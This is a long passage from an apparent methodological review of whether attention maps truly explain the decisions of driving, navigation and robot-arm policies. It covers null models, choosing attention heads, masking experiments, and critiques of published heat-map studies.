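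| Agent | What its reward covered | Scenarios tested | Attention on the planned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights | 3 | 7.1% |
| Minimal | The same, plus following the planned route | 50 | 33.5% |
| Complete | The same as minimal, plus comfort, the speed limit and time to collision | 50 | 16.4% |

The agents receive a list of 280 tokens instead of a camera image. Of these, 200 describe points on the road and 40 describe the eight nearest road users at five moments. The rest describe the car itself, traffic lights and the planned route. Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged the first attention layer's weights over heads and queries, then added them up for each kind of token.

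They calculated collision risk as

risk = 1 − T / 3

where T is the time in seconds until the car would hit another road user if both kept their present speeds. Risk is 1 at the moment of collision and 0 whenever T is three seconds or more.

Across all 3,676 time steps from the complete agent, risk had a correlation of 0.088 with attention to other road users. When the correlation was calculated separately for each scenario, the average over the 31 scenarios in which risk varied enough was 0.291, with an interval from 0.125 to 0.442. Each correlation was first converted with the Fisher transform, z = arctanh(correlation), which stretches values near 1 and −1, where correlations bunch together. The mean of the z values was then converted back to a correlation.

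Pooling can hide a relationship because scenarios differ in other ways. An agent may attend more to traffic whenever risk rises, yet attend to it less throughout a risky city scenario with a complicated road layout than in a quiet suburb. The pooled data mix these two patterns. Part of the gap between 0.088 and 0.291 also arises because the pooled figure includes 19 scenarios with nearly constant risk, which the average leaves out.

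The interval around 0.291 is about four times as wide as it would be if the time steps within a scenario were independent, so it appears to reflect the variation between scenarios, as it should. The study also reports that 80.6% of the individual correlations were statistically significant, but this figure is less reliable because risk and attention both change smoothly over time. *Nonsense associations in Markov random fields with pairwise dependence* (2024) describes how two unrelated series that drift often appear correlated.

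*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) describes a way to test whether two time series are independent. The test slides one series along the other, measures the association at each shift, and checks whether the association is unusually strong when the two are correctly aligned. At least one of the series must behave in much the same way throughout, so the test suits a long drive through traffic better than a short approach to a single crate.

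More road users nearby could raise both risk and the attention that road users receive. Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore recalculated the correlation between risk and this attention while holding the number of road users constant. It fell only from 0.262 to 0.247, so the number of road users explains little of the correlation.

Colour and contrast can't explain the link either, because the agents receive data about objects and no pixels. Proximity might explain it, since other road users usually get closer as the risk of collision rises, and an agent that attended to whatever was near would produce a similar correlation. Holding distance constant as well would test this, as would scenes with an equally close vehicle parked outside the car's lane.

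The comparison between rewards is less secure than the link with risk. Over the same 50 scenarios, the minimal agent had twice as much attention on the planned route as the complete agent. But the basic agent's 7.1% comes from only three scenarios, and that agent crashed in two of them. Each reward also had only one trained agent, so the study can't show how much two agents with the same reward would differ.

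Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report that the time-to-collision penalty made the complete agent attend more to other road users even when nothing threatened it. During calm periods, its attention to them was higher than the minimal agent's in 16 of 26 scenarios, by an average of 151%. That average excludes the other ten scenarios, where the gap was absent or reversed. If either agent were equally likely to have the higher attention in each scenario, the complete agent would lead in at least 16 of 26 about 16% of the time. Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge that the two agents also drove differently and so met different situations. Replaying the same recorded drives through both agents would remove that difference.

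### Comparing attention with a null model

An attention share well above chance can still have an uninteresting explanation. To check for one, the experimenter tests whether a null model, a simple rule or network that lacks the ability in question, would produce the same result. In the study of goal representations, the null model picked the landmark nearest the goal. This rule ignores where the agent is and so can't plan a route, yet it predicted the agents' attention better than the shortest route did. The researchers tested 4,096 combinations of position and goal, and the lengths of the routes through different landmarks support the same conclusion.

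| Landmark on the route | Average route length |
|---|---|
| Best landmark | 5.4 cells |
| Most-attended landmark, first training run | 9.0 cells |
| Most-attended landmark, second training run | 11.8 cells |
| Random landmark | 11.3 cells |

In the second run, the landmark with the most attention was no better for planning a route than a random one.

In the hall with the crate, rival rules might pick the nearest object, the most salient object, or the object closest to the centre of the image. The experimenter can measure how much of the policy's attention falls on the object each rule picks and compare that with the attention on the obstacle that blocks the route. The comparison is informative only in scenes where the rules pick different objects. If the red crate blocks the route and is also the nearest, most salient and most central object in view, all four explanations predict the same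 heat map.

An untrained network is another useful null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, whose internal activity appeared to track whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

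For a navigation policy, the experimenter can make many copies of the network with random weights and measure the path effect in each. If k of B copies show an effect at least as large as the trained policy's, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 99 copies matches the trained policy, p is 0.01. This would show that the effect depends on training, but the paper calls such a test a low bar. A policy that had only learned to favour the centre of the image would pass it easily, so the experimenter also needs the simple rules.

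### Choosing layers and heads

A policy with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 heat maps per frame. Even if none of the heads responded to the crate's position, about seven would show a path effect at the usual 5% level by chance. In that case, an experimenter who checked every head and published only the strongest result would almost certainly report a false effect.

Averaging over all heads avoids having to choose among them but can hide what individual heads do. In the robot-arm policy that *Action QFormer* (2026) examines, some heads attend mainly to the area near the target object, while others attend to irrelevant parts of the image. A few heads can also dominate the average. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) examines a model that locates objects named in a text, and its average maps focus on the right object. Maps from the 20 most relevant heads alone look much the same, but without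 those heads the pattern largely disappears.

The layer with the most attention on the image may also be the wrong one to measure. *CLAIM* (2025) reports that in one vision-language model, the first two layers attended most strongly to the image but contributed little to understanding it.

Another problem arises if an experimenter selects heads because they attend to the relevant object, then uses those heads to show that the policy attends to relevant objects. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) calls this double dipping, or using the same data to choose a question and to answer it, and traces complaints about it back to the 1940s. Selecting scenes can have the same effect. Benabdelouahad and colleagues picked the 16 scenarios in which the correlation between risk and attention was above 0.3, then reported an average correlation of 0.522 for those scenarios. That average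 had to be above 0.3, so the 0.291 from all 31 scenarios is the fairer figure.

Choosing heads on one set of data and testing them on another solves the problem. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) used four episodes to rank every head of a robot-arm policy by its attention to the object that mattered at each stage of the task. It then used the top head, head 3 in layer 12, for all its main experiments, including sets of tasks that were not used to choose it. For the crate, the experimenter could choose heads in half of the halls and measure the path effect in the other half. Splitting by frame wouldn't work, because nearly identical neighbouring frames would end up in both halves.

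*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applied such a split to a small language model with 144 heads. It measured the effect of switching heads off, not their attention weights, but the same statistics apply to both. Huang used 100 examples of a copying task to choose the five heads that mattered most, and another 100 to test them. On the new examples, switching off the chosen five did more damage than switching off any of 1,000 random sets of five.

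The result held up, but the stronger claim that the heads mattered especially for copying did not. Huang tested that claim by comparing the damage to copying with the damage to an arithmetic task. The first run gave a p-value of 0.078, and a larger run, which Huang had committed to in advance, gave 0.274. Similarly, a path effect can be real without being specific to obstacles, if the chosen heads attend to anything in the direction of travel.

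The rule for choosing heads has to be exact enough that someone else can repeat it. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), researchers tried to rebuild one of their selections of ten heads from the procedure they had described, and recovered only three. The stored selection used an earlier labelling method and a different reference layer. Correcting the reference layer alone recovered seven.

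Even a well-documented choice of heads may leave out some that matter. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) checked a published list of heads in a vision-language model. Other researchers had compiled the list by recording which heads attend to the part of a picture the model is describing. It included only 4 of the 16 heads that pass information to later steps, and none of the 16 that determine the language of the answer. Heads chosen for their attention to the crate may likewise process its appearance, while other heads that attend little to it may determine how it affects the route.

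## Whether the policy uses what it attends to

Control episodes that compare only attention don't show whether the policy steers around an obstacle because it attends to it. Suppose the red crate gets more attention when it blocks the route than when it stands to the side, and neither its size nor its position in the image explains the difference. To conclude that the policy steers around the crate because of this attention, we would also need to show that information from the crate's patches changes the waypoints and moves them away from the crate.

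A robot's steering around the crate doesn't show that the policy uses its attention to the crate. When the crate moves onto the path, attention and route both change, but the route could depend on something else that changes at the same time, such as the strip of free floor beside the crate. Attention weights also don't show what later layers do with the information. In the OSMA-Bench study, a classifier could usually identify the obstacle from the features one model passed to its action generator, though models of that type hardly changed their motion to suit the obstacle.

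To test the missing premises, an experimenter has to remove the information the policy gets from the crate and measure how much the action changes.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers have argued over this gap since *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which Jain and Wallace examined recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. The attention weights correlated only weakly with how much each word mattered to the output, as measured by gradients or by leaving the word out. Jain and Wallace then kept each text fixed and, for many texts, found very different attention weights that gave almost the same output. If a network classifies a film review as negative whether the weight falls on "awful" or on "the", the weight on "awful" can hardly be the reason for that classification.

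Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, and that a trained network might never produce such weights. So they trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. They then used both sets of weights to guide a simpler network that handles each word on its own. The original weights worked better, so they carried information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only possible one. On some datasets, though, networks with equal weights on every word did about as well as those with learned weights, so there was little for attention to explain.

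The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an explanation. The stricter sense matters for the crate, because an engineer wants to know whether the route would change if the policy received no information from the crate. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results don't show that any particular network depends on what it attends to in this way, and Jain and Wallace's don't rule it out. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection about unrealistic weights also applies to any experiment that alters a network or its input, because the change may make the network behave in ways that reveal little about how it normally works.

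### Editing the scene in video games

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen extended the problem to agents that act. They noted that researchers often used an attribution map to explain a game-playing agent's strategy without testing the explanation. They tested some of these explanations by changing the game scene.

In Breakout, players can score heavily by knocking a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sending the ball behind it. Attribution maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims for it. If it does, the highlighted region should move when the tunnel moves. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored parts of the scene, the highlighted region did not move with the tunnel. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent used it to guide its play. Altering the displayed score worsened the agent's play by varying amounts,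 but the maps stayed similar.

The Breakout result undermines a claim about the agent's strategy, and the Amidar result shows that a map can stay the same when behaviour changes. Like Guo and colleagues, Atrey and colleagues treat such maps as a source of hypotheses. But their experiments changed the whole scene and didn't measure how much each region contributed to a single action.

### The Interventional Significance Score

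The random blurring in *Embodied Interpretability*, which gives each image region an Interventional Significance Score, does measure this for robot arms. In each round, a program blurs randomly chosen cells of a 7 by 7 grid and records the squared distance between the new action and the original one. After N rounds, the score of region i is

score = [(1 − m₁ᵢ)D₁ + (1 − m₂ᵢ)D₂ + … + (1 − m_Nᵢ)D_N] / (N(1 − p))

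where D₁ is the squared distance in the first round, m₁ᵢ is 1 if that round kept the region sharp and 0 if it blurred it, and p is the probability of keeping a region sharp. The sum therefore includes only the rounds that blurred the region, and N(1 − p) is the expected number of them.

Suppose p is 0.5, and four rounds for the red crate give these results.

| Regions blurred | Squared change in action |
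|---|---|
| Crate and wall | 8 |
| Crate and floor | 8 |
| Wall and floor | 0 |
| None | 0 |

The crate scores (8 + 8) / 2 = 8. The wall and the floor score 4 each, although blurring them has no effect, because their points come from the rounds that also blurred the crate. Subtracting the average change over all rounds, which is also 4, leaves 4 for the crate and 0 for the others. The paper leaves this step out because it doesn't affect the ranking of regions. But it does affect their shares of the total, raising the crate's from half to all of it, so anyone who wants to compare this score with an attention share should subtract the average.

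The squared distance stands in for a change in the policy's whole range of possible actions. If the actions scatter around one best action with a fixed spread σ, the usual measure of the difference between two such ranges (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

difference = (squared distance between the best actions) / 2σ²

This score is unreliable when a policy has two good options. A robot facing the crate may be equally ready to pass on the left or the right, and blurring a poster could change which side it picks. The distance between the two routes is large, so the poster would get a high score even though both routes are safe. The score assumes a single dominant option, as acknowledged in the paper.

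The researchers used 100 rounds and set p to 0.3. They describe p in some passages as the probability of keeping a region and in others as the masking ratio, so a typical round may blur either 70% or 30% of the image. Scoring one moment took 5.18 seconds, while computing one action took 0.079 seconds, so the method is suitable for analysing recordings but too slow for monitoring a moving robot.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

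The second measure in the paper summarises how much of the policy's sensitivity falls on things that shouldn't matter. The researchers divided each image into the robot itself, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and everything else, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. They called everything else "nuisance". The ratio is

NMR@k = (nuisance pixels among the top k%) / (all pixels among the top k%)

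where the top k% are the pixels with the highest scores. If 29 of the 100 highest-scoring pixels lie on the background, the ratio is 0.29. A policy that uses only the robot and the relevant objects should come close to 0.

The researchers computed the ratio for π0.5, a vision-language-action model for robot arms, on 41 simulated tasks. They ran each task with five random seeds and 25 trials per seed. The ratio for the top 10% had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so the arm failed more often on tasks where its actions depended more on the background.

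The correlation is strong, but its 205 data points (41 tasks with five seeds each) are closer to 41 independent ones. On 13 of the 18 tasks the model had trained on, all five seeds had the same success rate. The model also succeeded in 59% of trials on those 18 tasks but 24% on the 23 new ones, so any difference between the two groups, such as less familiar backgrounds in the new tasks, could produce a negative correlation without causing the failures. The researchers also tried five values of k and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation.

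They also altered the nuisance regions and checked whether the maps from their score and from raw attention changed most when the actions did. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. This test somewhat favours their score, because the score is itself computed from changes in action.

The ratio depends on what is counted as nuisance. A simulator can label every pixel as wall, cup or gripper, but a person still has to decide whether the wall matters. Treating walls as nuisance is usually reasonable for an arm at a table, but not for a robot driving through a building, where walls show where it can go.

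### Four navigation models

Makowski and colleagues used the same score for the four navigation models whose maps they compared with regions marked by hand at 200 decision points. These models choose among moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping, so the researchers compared the paths that the chosen actions would produce. For a plan of h steps,

change = (1/h) × sum over the steps of [squared distance between positions + λ × difference in heading]

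where λ sets how much a turn counts relative to a forward step. They also made gradient-based maps with a method called integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as a corrupted input changes gradually into the real one.

The precision of a map is the fraction of its highest-ranked pixels that lie in the marked regions.

| Model | Type of map | Top 1% | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
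| CorrectNav | Blurring | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| CorrectNav | Gradients | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | Blurring | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| AwareVLN | Gradients | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | Blurring | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| DualVLN | Gradients | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | Blurring | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| NaVILA | Gradients | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

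Makowski and colleagues conclude that the models are about as sensitive to regions people judged irrelevant as to relevant ones. They suggest that the models may have learned accidental correlations, or that the training data weren't varied enough.

The second half of that comparison needs a chance level, which the study doesn't report, but the table allows a rough estimate. If 40% of the pixels in the top half of a map lie in marked regions, those regions must cover at least 20% of the image. If the bottom half contains no more marked pixels than the top half, the regions cover at most 40%. A random map would then have a precision of 0.2 to 0.4. DualVLN's gradient map, at 0.42, may be barely better than chance, while CorrectNav's, at 0.66, is clearly better. If the marked regions covered 30% of the image, a precision of 0.55 would make a marked pixel almost three times as likely as an unmarked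 one to be in the top 1%. So the models probably favour the regions that people marked.

Human judgement is an uncertain standard too. The study reports no figure for agreement between annotators, and two people might well mark different parts of a hallway. People may also mark the staircase named in the instruction but leave out the floor edge that shows where the robot can drive. A model that responds to that edge would then lose precision, even though the edge is relevant to the task. An experimenter can avoid part of this problem in the corridor with the crate by removing an object and recomputing the best route, as in the definition of task relevance.

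Makowski and colleagues also found that a change in action doesn't predict failure well. They blurred part of each model's stored images, starting with the oldest, and let the models drive.

| Model | Success, nothing blurred | Half of memory blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

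In tests at fixed points along a route, blurring substantially changed CorrectNav's actions, yet its success rate fell the least. AwareVLN's actions were less sensitive to blurring than NaVILA's, but its success rate fell more. These results can differ because a policy can recover from a wrong turn, while a small error at a critical doorway can ruin an episode. Tests of whether a policy uses what it attends to therefore need to measure both its immediate actions and the outcome of the full episode.

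### What a mask leaves behind

Any mask also adds something to the image. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) hid parts of the scene from robot arms by filling the region with the background colour, filling it with black, or turning it into a coarse mosaic. The table gives the average drop in success, in percentage points, over four sets of simulated tasks.

| Region hidden | Fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
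|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | Background colour | 76 | 48 | 60 |
| Target object | Black | 46 | 16 | 47 |
| Target object | Mosaic | 29 | 14 | 18 |
| Gripper | Background colour | 53 | 52 | 3 |
| Gripper | Black | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Gripper | Mosaic | 12 | 35 | 0 |
| Whole robot | Background colour | 56 | 69 | 18 |
| Whole robot | Black | 14 | 66 | 9 |
| Whole robot | Mosaic | 19 | 67 | 4 |
| Background | Black | 25 | 30 | 27 |
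| Background | Mosaic | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Hiding the target lowered π0.5's score by 29 to 76 points, depending only on the fill. This is probably because a black or mosaic patch keeps the object's outline and so still shows where it is. The gripper results fit this explanation. π0.5 lost only 7 points when the gripper was blacked out, but 53 when the gripper blended into the background. An experimenter who used only black patches would conclude that the model barely needs to see the gripper.

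A black patch in the shape of the crate would likewise look like a black crate, and a good policy would steer round it. If the route stayed the same, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't use the crate.

The models also differ in how much they depend on seeing the robot. Hiding the whole robot left OpenVLA with almost no successes whatever the fill, while OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the same model that produces actions differently, lost at most 18 points. Shi and colleagues interpret the losses from hiding the background as evidence that policies exploit the layout of the scene. But blacking out most of an image also makes it unlike the training images, and the much smaller losses from a mosaic suggest that this unfamiliarity causes part of the drop.

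A fourth model, X-VLA, succeeded in 98.6% of episodes on one set of tasks when the target was visible, and still succeeded in 94.2% after Shi and colleagues filled the target with the background colour. It may have learned where the objects it had to pick up usually are.

Blocking connections inside the network avoids painting over the image but can have side effects. Shi and colleagues stopped the part of π0.5 that generates actions from reading the instruction directly, and its average success rate fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. Blocking two formatting tokens, which mark the start of the text and a line break, reduced the average to 88.4%, and the success rate on the longest tasks fell from 93.5% to 57.5%. Those tokens carry no information about the task, but they may act as attention sinks, in which case blocking them would disturb the rest of the computation. A drop in success after a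 block is therefore not enough to show that the blocked tokens held useful information, and it helps to know whether the network still works normally with the block in place.

### Attention on the object, arm at the old place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made that check in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* and found a policy that attended to one place but moved to another. They studied six vision-language-action models for robot arms on simulated tasks such as putting a named grocery item in a basket. During training, each named item was always in the same place. In the test, they swapped it with another object, left the instruction unchanged, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

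Five of the models closed the gripper at the old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the moved object. π0.5 closed it at the old place in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42.

Zhang and colleagues tested what sent the arms there by keeping the scene the same and requesting a different object in it. Three models went where the scene's usual task would have taken them, so they were responding to the scene. The others, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. They were responding to the instruction, but by retrieving a familiar location.

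For most of the models, the explanation may be that they could no longer locate an object by name. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of an object's name to the object after it had moved. In π0.5, this attention was 6.4 times the average for the image. It fell to 1.3 times when the instruction named something else, so the high attention wasn't due to the object's appearance. In four of the other models it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average, and they didn't measure it in the sixth. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle rose from 0% to 30%.

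π0.5's attention passed a test much like a control episode, since it followed the relevant object to a new place and depended on the instruction. But the arm usually went to the object's old place.

The instruction can affect π0.5's actions by two routes. In the first, which Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the second, action tokens attend to the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, and ran 200 episodes with moved objects under each condition.

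| Route blocked | First close on the moved object | First close at the old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column uses a strict count, so it starts at 29 rather than 42. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's object had been in training, so the arm might have gone there because it had learned to reach for that spot. Zhang and colleagues didn't count those cases but kept the episodes in the total. At most 120 of the 200 episodes could count, so 64 is more than half the maximum. The figures for completed tasks include the two uncounted tasks.

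Blocking the grounding pathway cut the reaches from 29 to 0, which shows that the model used what its attention found. The direct pathway interfered with reaching, since the count rose to 64 when it was blocked. The arm's movement therefore depended on both the object's current position and its remembered one, and usually followed the remembered one. A repeat with 250 episodes gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches normally, 0 without the grounding pathway and 71 without the direct one.

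π0.5 still worked with either pathway blocked when objects were in their usual places. It closed on the right object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct pathway and, in the repeat, in 213 of 250 without the grounding pathway. Either pathway can lead the model to an object in its training position, so training never forced the model to rely on the image.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention the action tokens themselves put on the moved object. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the number of reaches, which was the largest change in the arm's behaviour, but left this attention almost unchanged, at 1.04 times its usual value in the median episode. Measuring this attention alone would therefore have missed the change.

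To confirm what the direct pathway carries, the researchers let the image tokens attend to one instruction and the action tokens to another. When the requested object was alphabet soup, 29 of 50 first gripper closes were at the soup's old location if the action tokens attended to the soup instruction, compared with 9 if the action tokens attended to another object's instruction or none.

The researchers then used the two effects to correct the model. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. At each step, they replaced the model's own adjustment v with

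v + a × g − b × d

where g is the part of v that disappears when image tokens can't read the object names, and d is the part that disappears when action tokens can't read the instruction. With a = 5 and b = 1, and no retraining, the arm reached moved objects in 52.6% of episodes on one benchmark, up from 22.0%, and completed 40.8% of the tasks, up from 16.6%. Success on the original tasks slipped from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name drew no particular attention to the bottle, and on π0, whose attention didn't follow moved objects, it produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes. Attention to the right object was apparently necessary for the correction to work, though not sufficient for the arm to reach the object.

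This evidence comes from simulated arms at a table, and the detailed result comes from a single model. Navigation policies could fail in a similar way if obstacles were always in the same places during training. If a crate were moved, a policy trained in one building might attend to the crate in its new position but still swerve around its old position.

### Masking the obstacle on and off the path

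For navigation, one experiment can provide both kinds of evidence. The experimenter takes the matched episodes with the crate on and off the path, measures the crate's share of attention in each, then hides the crate in both and measures how far the planned route shifts. The driving study that digitally removed pedestrians measured the shift this way but did not measure attention.

The best way to mask the crate is usually to substitute an image of the same view with the hall empty. In simulation, the program can render the view without the crate, its shadow or its reflection. In a real building, the image can come from the baseline episode. This avoids black patches and blurred edges. It also makes the shift in the policy's route directly comparable with the crate's task relevance, which is how far the best route shifts when the crate is removed. Suppose the best route shifts by 0.20 metres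 per waypoint for the on-path crate and 0 for the off-path one. Three policies could all give 0.26 of their attention to the on-path crate and 0.14 to the off-path one, but still respond differently when the crate is removed.

| Policy | Shift when the on-path crate disappears | Shift when the off-path crate disappears |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 m | 0.01 m |
| B | 0.18 m | 0.15 m |
| C | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |

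Attention alone doesn't show how the three policies differ. Policy A uses the crate when the crate is on the path and hardly uses it otherwise, so its attention to the off-path crate does little harm. That attention may serve to detect whether the crate is in the way. Policy B changes its route for the crate wherever the crate stands, although its attention depends on the path as much as policy A's does. Policy C hardly uses the crate's appearance. If it avoids the crate anyway, it may be following a remembered route, as the arms did.

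The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. When the on-path crate disappears, the route should become straighter. A policy that had been steering towards the crate would also show a large shift, so the experimenter should compare how closely each planned route passes the crate's position.

If the experimenter must cover the crate rather than remove it, the same patch should also be placed over the empty floor at both positions. A policy that swerves round the patch in an empty hall is treating the patch as an obstacle. As in the landmark test of Sun and colleagues, placing an equal patch elsewhere in the image shows how much any covering disturbs the policy. Trying two or three fills for the patch shows whether the conclusion depends on the fill.

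The mask has to remove the crate from everything the policy receives. The policy in *Goal-guided Transformer-enabled Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Autonomous Navigation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) takes in the four most recent fisheye images together, so hiding the crate in only the latest would leave it visible in the other three. A second camera, a depth sensor or a longer memory creates the same problem.

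Removing the crate from the image shows whether the policy uses the crate, but not whether it does so through the attention the experimenter measured. To test that, the experimenter has to block attention to the crate inside the network. Huang and colleagues' policy suits this test because it is small. It turns the goal's position into a token, adds it to the list of image patches, and processes the list in two layers with four heads each. The experimenter can stop other tokens from attending to the crate's patches in the first layer, the second, or both. If removing the crate from the image shifts the route by 0.18 metres but blocking attention to it in the measured layer shifts the route by only 0.02 metres, the policy gets most of its information about the crate some other way.

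Blocking attention to the crate shifts that attention to the remaining patches, which could itself change the policy's output. To control for this, the experimenter can separately block a set of floor patches that normally receives as much attention as the crate. In the second layer, patches beside the crate may already contain information about it, so blocking only the crate can underestimate the crate's effect. Shi and colleagues addressed a related problem, information bypassing a single blocked layer, by blocking three, five or seven neighbouring layers at once. If the policy has only two layers, the experimenter can block both.

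If a policy chooses among four actions, the experimenter should compare the action probabilities, because the probability of turning left may fall from 90% to 60% without changing the policy's choice. If the policy samples its routes at random, the experimenter should use the same random seed for both versions of the image, as in the matched episodes.

Finally, the policy should drive in a simulation that removes the crate from the camera images but keeps it solid. If the policy depends on the image, it should hit the on-path crate in most episodes and drive past the off-path one as before. If it still goes round the invisible crate, it must have another source of information, such as memory or a sensor that the experimenter forgot to mask.

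## What published attention studies of navigation have controlled for

Researchers often publish heat maps alongside a new navigation policy. If they use the maps to explain why the policy works, they have to rule out other explanations for the maps. This matters less when the maps are only illustrations and the main result is how often the policy reaches its goal, because that result doesn't depend on the maps.

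### Maps as illustration

Li and colleagues show attention maps for two depth images, one of the hallway with the two open doorways and one of a staircase. In the staircase image, attention spreads over the floor in front of the stairs and peaks at the bottom of them. They suggest that the layer attends to boundaries between free space and obstacles and to important places such as doorways. Colour can't explain these patterns because the images show only depth, but abrupt changes in depth could. Corners, doorways and stairs all produce such changes, and a layer that responded to any of them would give similar maps.

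The main result doesn't depend on the maps. The policy succeeded in 93.3% of episodes in buildings it hadn't trained in. A version that received the positions where the depth images were taken, but not the images themselves, succeeded in 66.4%. The policy therefore uses something in the images, though not necessarily the doorways. Hiding the doorway patches, and separately an equal number of other patches, would test whether it uses the doorways.

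*CMRL* compares Grad-CAM maps of its drone policy with those of an earlier policy, MAVRL. The new policy's maps highlight small obstacles and the outlines of large ones more strongly, while MAVRL's are more diffuse. The researchers call this comparison qualitative and rely on success rates for their main claim. Their policy reached its goal in 77% of simulated flights among columns 1 to 5 centimetres wide, compared with 30% for MAVRL.

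The image encoder's training may be enough to explain the maps. The encoder learned to turn each depth image into a version with obstacle edges thickened to allow for the drone's size, whereas MAVRL's encoder learned to reproduce the original image. An encoder trained on thickened edges would probably pick out the edges of every obstacle, on or off the drone's path. Replaying the same images with a different target position would show whether the policy is any more selective than its encoder. The training did raise the success rate among the thinnest columns from 26% to 63% in policies without a memory.

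*FocusNav* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds attention to the route into a policy for a humanoid robot. The policy predicts a series of waypoints, and each waypoint supplies a query that collects information from a bird's-eye map of the surroundings. In the published attention maps, attention is concentrated around the robot's feet for a near waypoint and further along the planned path for a distant one.

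This pattern could come from the design alone. The queries and the map patches encode their positions in the same coordinates, which encourages each query to attend to the area around its own waypoint, whether that area contains an obstacle or bare floor. One could test this by removing an obstacle beside a waypoint and checking whether the attention changes.

Success rates again provide stronger evidence that the policy works. Zhang and colleagues trained each design three times and tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. On rough ground with moving obstacles, the design with waypoint attention succeeded in 74% of episodes, compared with 64% for a design whose queries came from the robot's posture and motion and 50% for one without attention. The full system, which also ignores distant waypoints when the robot is unsteady, succeeded in 87%.

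### Conclusions that rest on maps

In *Narrate2Nav*, the researchers trained the policy's image encoder with the help of written descriptions of each scene. They credit those descriptions for the focus on people in the robot's path that appears in the policy's attention maps. Their evidence is two selected scenes, in both of which the robot should stop and let people pass. The three comparison policies differ from the new one in much more than the written descriptions, so the maps can't show which difference explains that focus.

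The study includes a version trained without text. Its average path error was 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the full policy, but the researchers show no maps for it. Comparing maps of the same scenes from both versions would test their explanation directly.

Like the maps of Li and colleagues, these seem to come from a layer that receives no information about the goal, here the last layer of the image encoder. The encoder may highlight people wherever they stand, with later layers determining who is in the way. That would be a reasonable design, but it wouldn't support the claim that the encoder's attention is specific to the navigation task. The policy's real-world results don't depend on this question. Across four situations, it reached its goal in an average of 8.5 out of 10 trials, compared with 6 for the best other policy. The researchers left out a fifth situation, driving through crowds,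 because every policy did badly there.

Rajbhandari and colleagues draw the broadest conclusions from their SHAP maps for bee-inspired drones. They infer that the drones steer away from strong optic flow and rely most on places where the flow changes abruptly. They recommend this strategy for real drones and suggest that real bees also respond strongly to such changes. They made the maps by recording flights by one trained agent and computing SHAP values for four separately trained agents on those recordings.

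All four agents showed the same pattern. Rajbhandari and colleagues conclude that it comes from "the task and observation space" and isn't a quirk of one agent. The agreement makes a quirk unlikely, but all four agents had the same task and observations, so comparing them can't separate their effects.

Comparing columns in different positions could separate responses to optic flow from responses to danger. Like the off-path crate, a column well to the side moves across the image faster than an equally distant one that the drone is about to hit, so it stands out more in the optic flow. An agent that responds only to flow should attend more to the column at the side, while one that responds to danger should attend more to the column ahead. Rajbhandari and colleagues plan to compare agents trained for different goals, such as landing or passing through gaps, which would also help isolate the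 effect of the task. Testing their suggestion about bees would require experiments on the insects.

### Measuring how maps follow an instruction

In *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured maps over many episodes for policies that follow multi-stage instructions, such as walking past a pool table and then stopping in front of a television. Maps made with existing methods hardly changed from one stage to the next. Their own method multiplies attention by gradients, estimates which part of the instruction each camera image relates to, and gives more weight to words supported by earlier images from the current stage.

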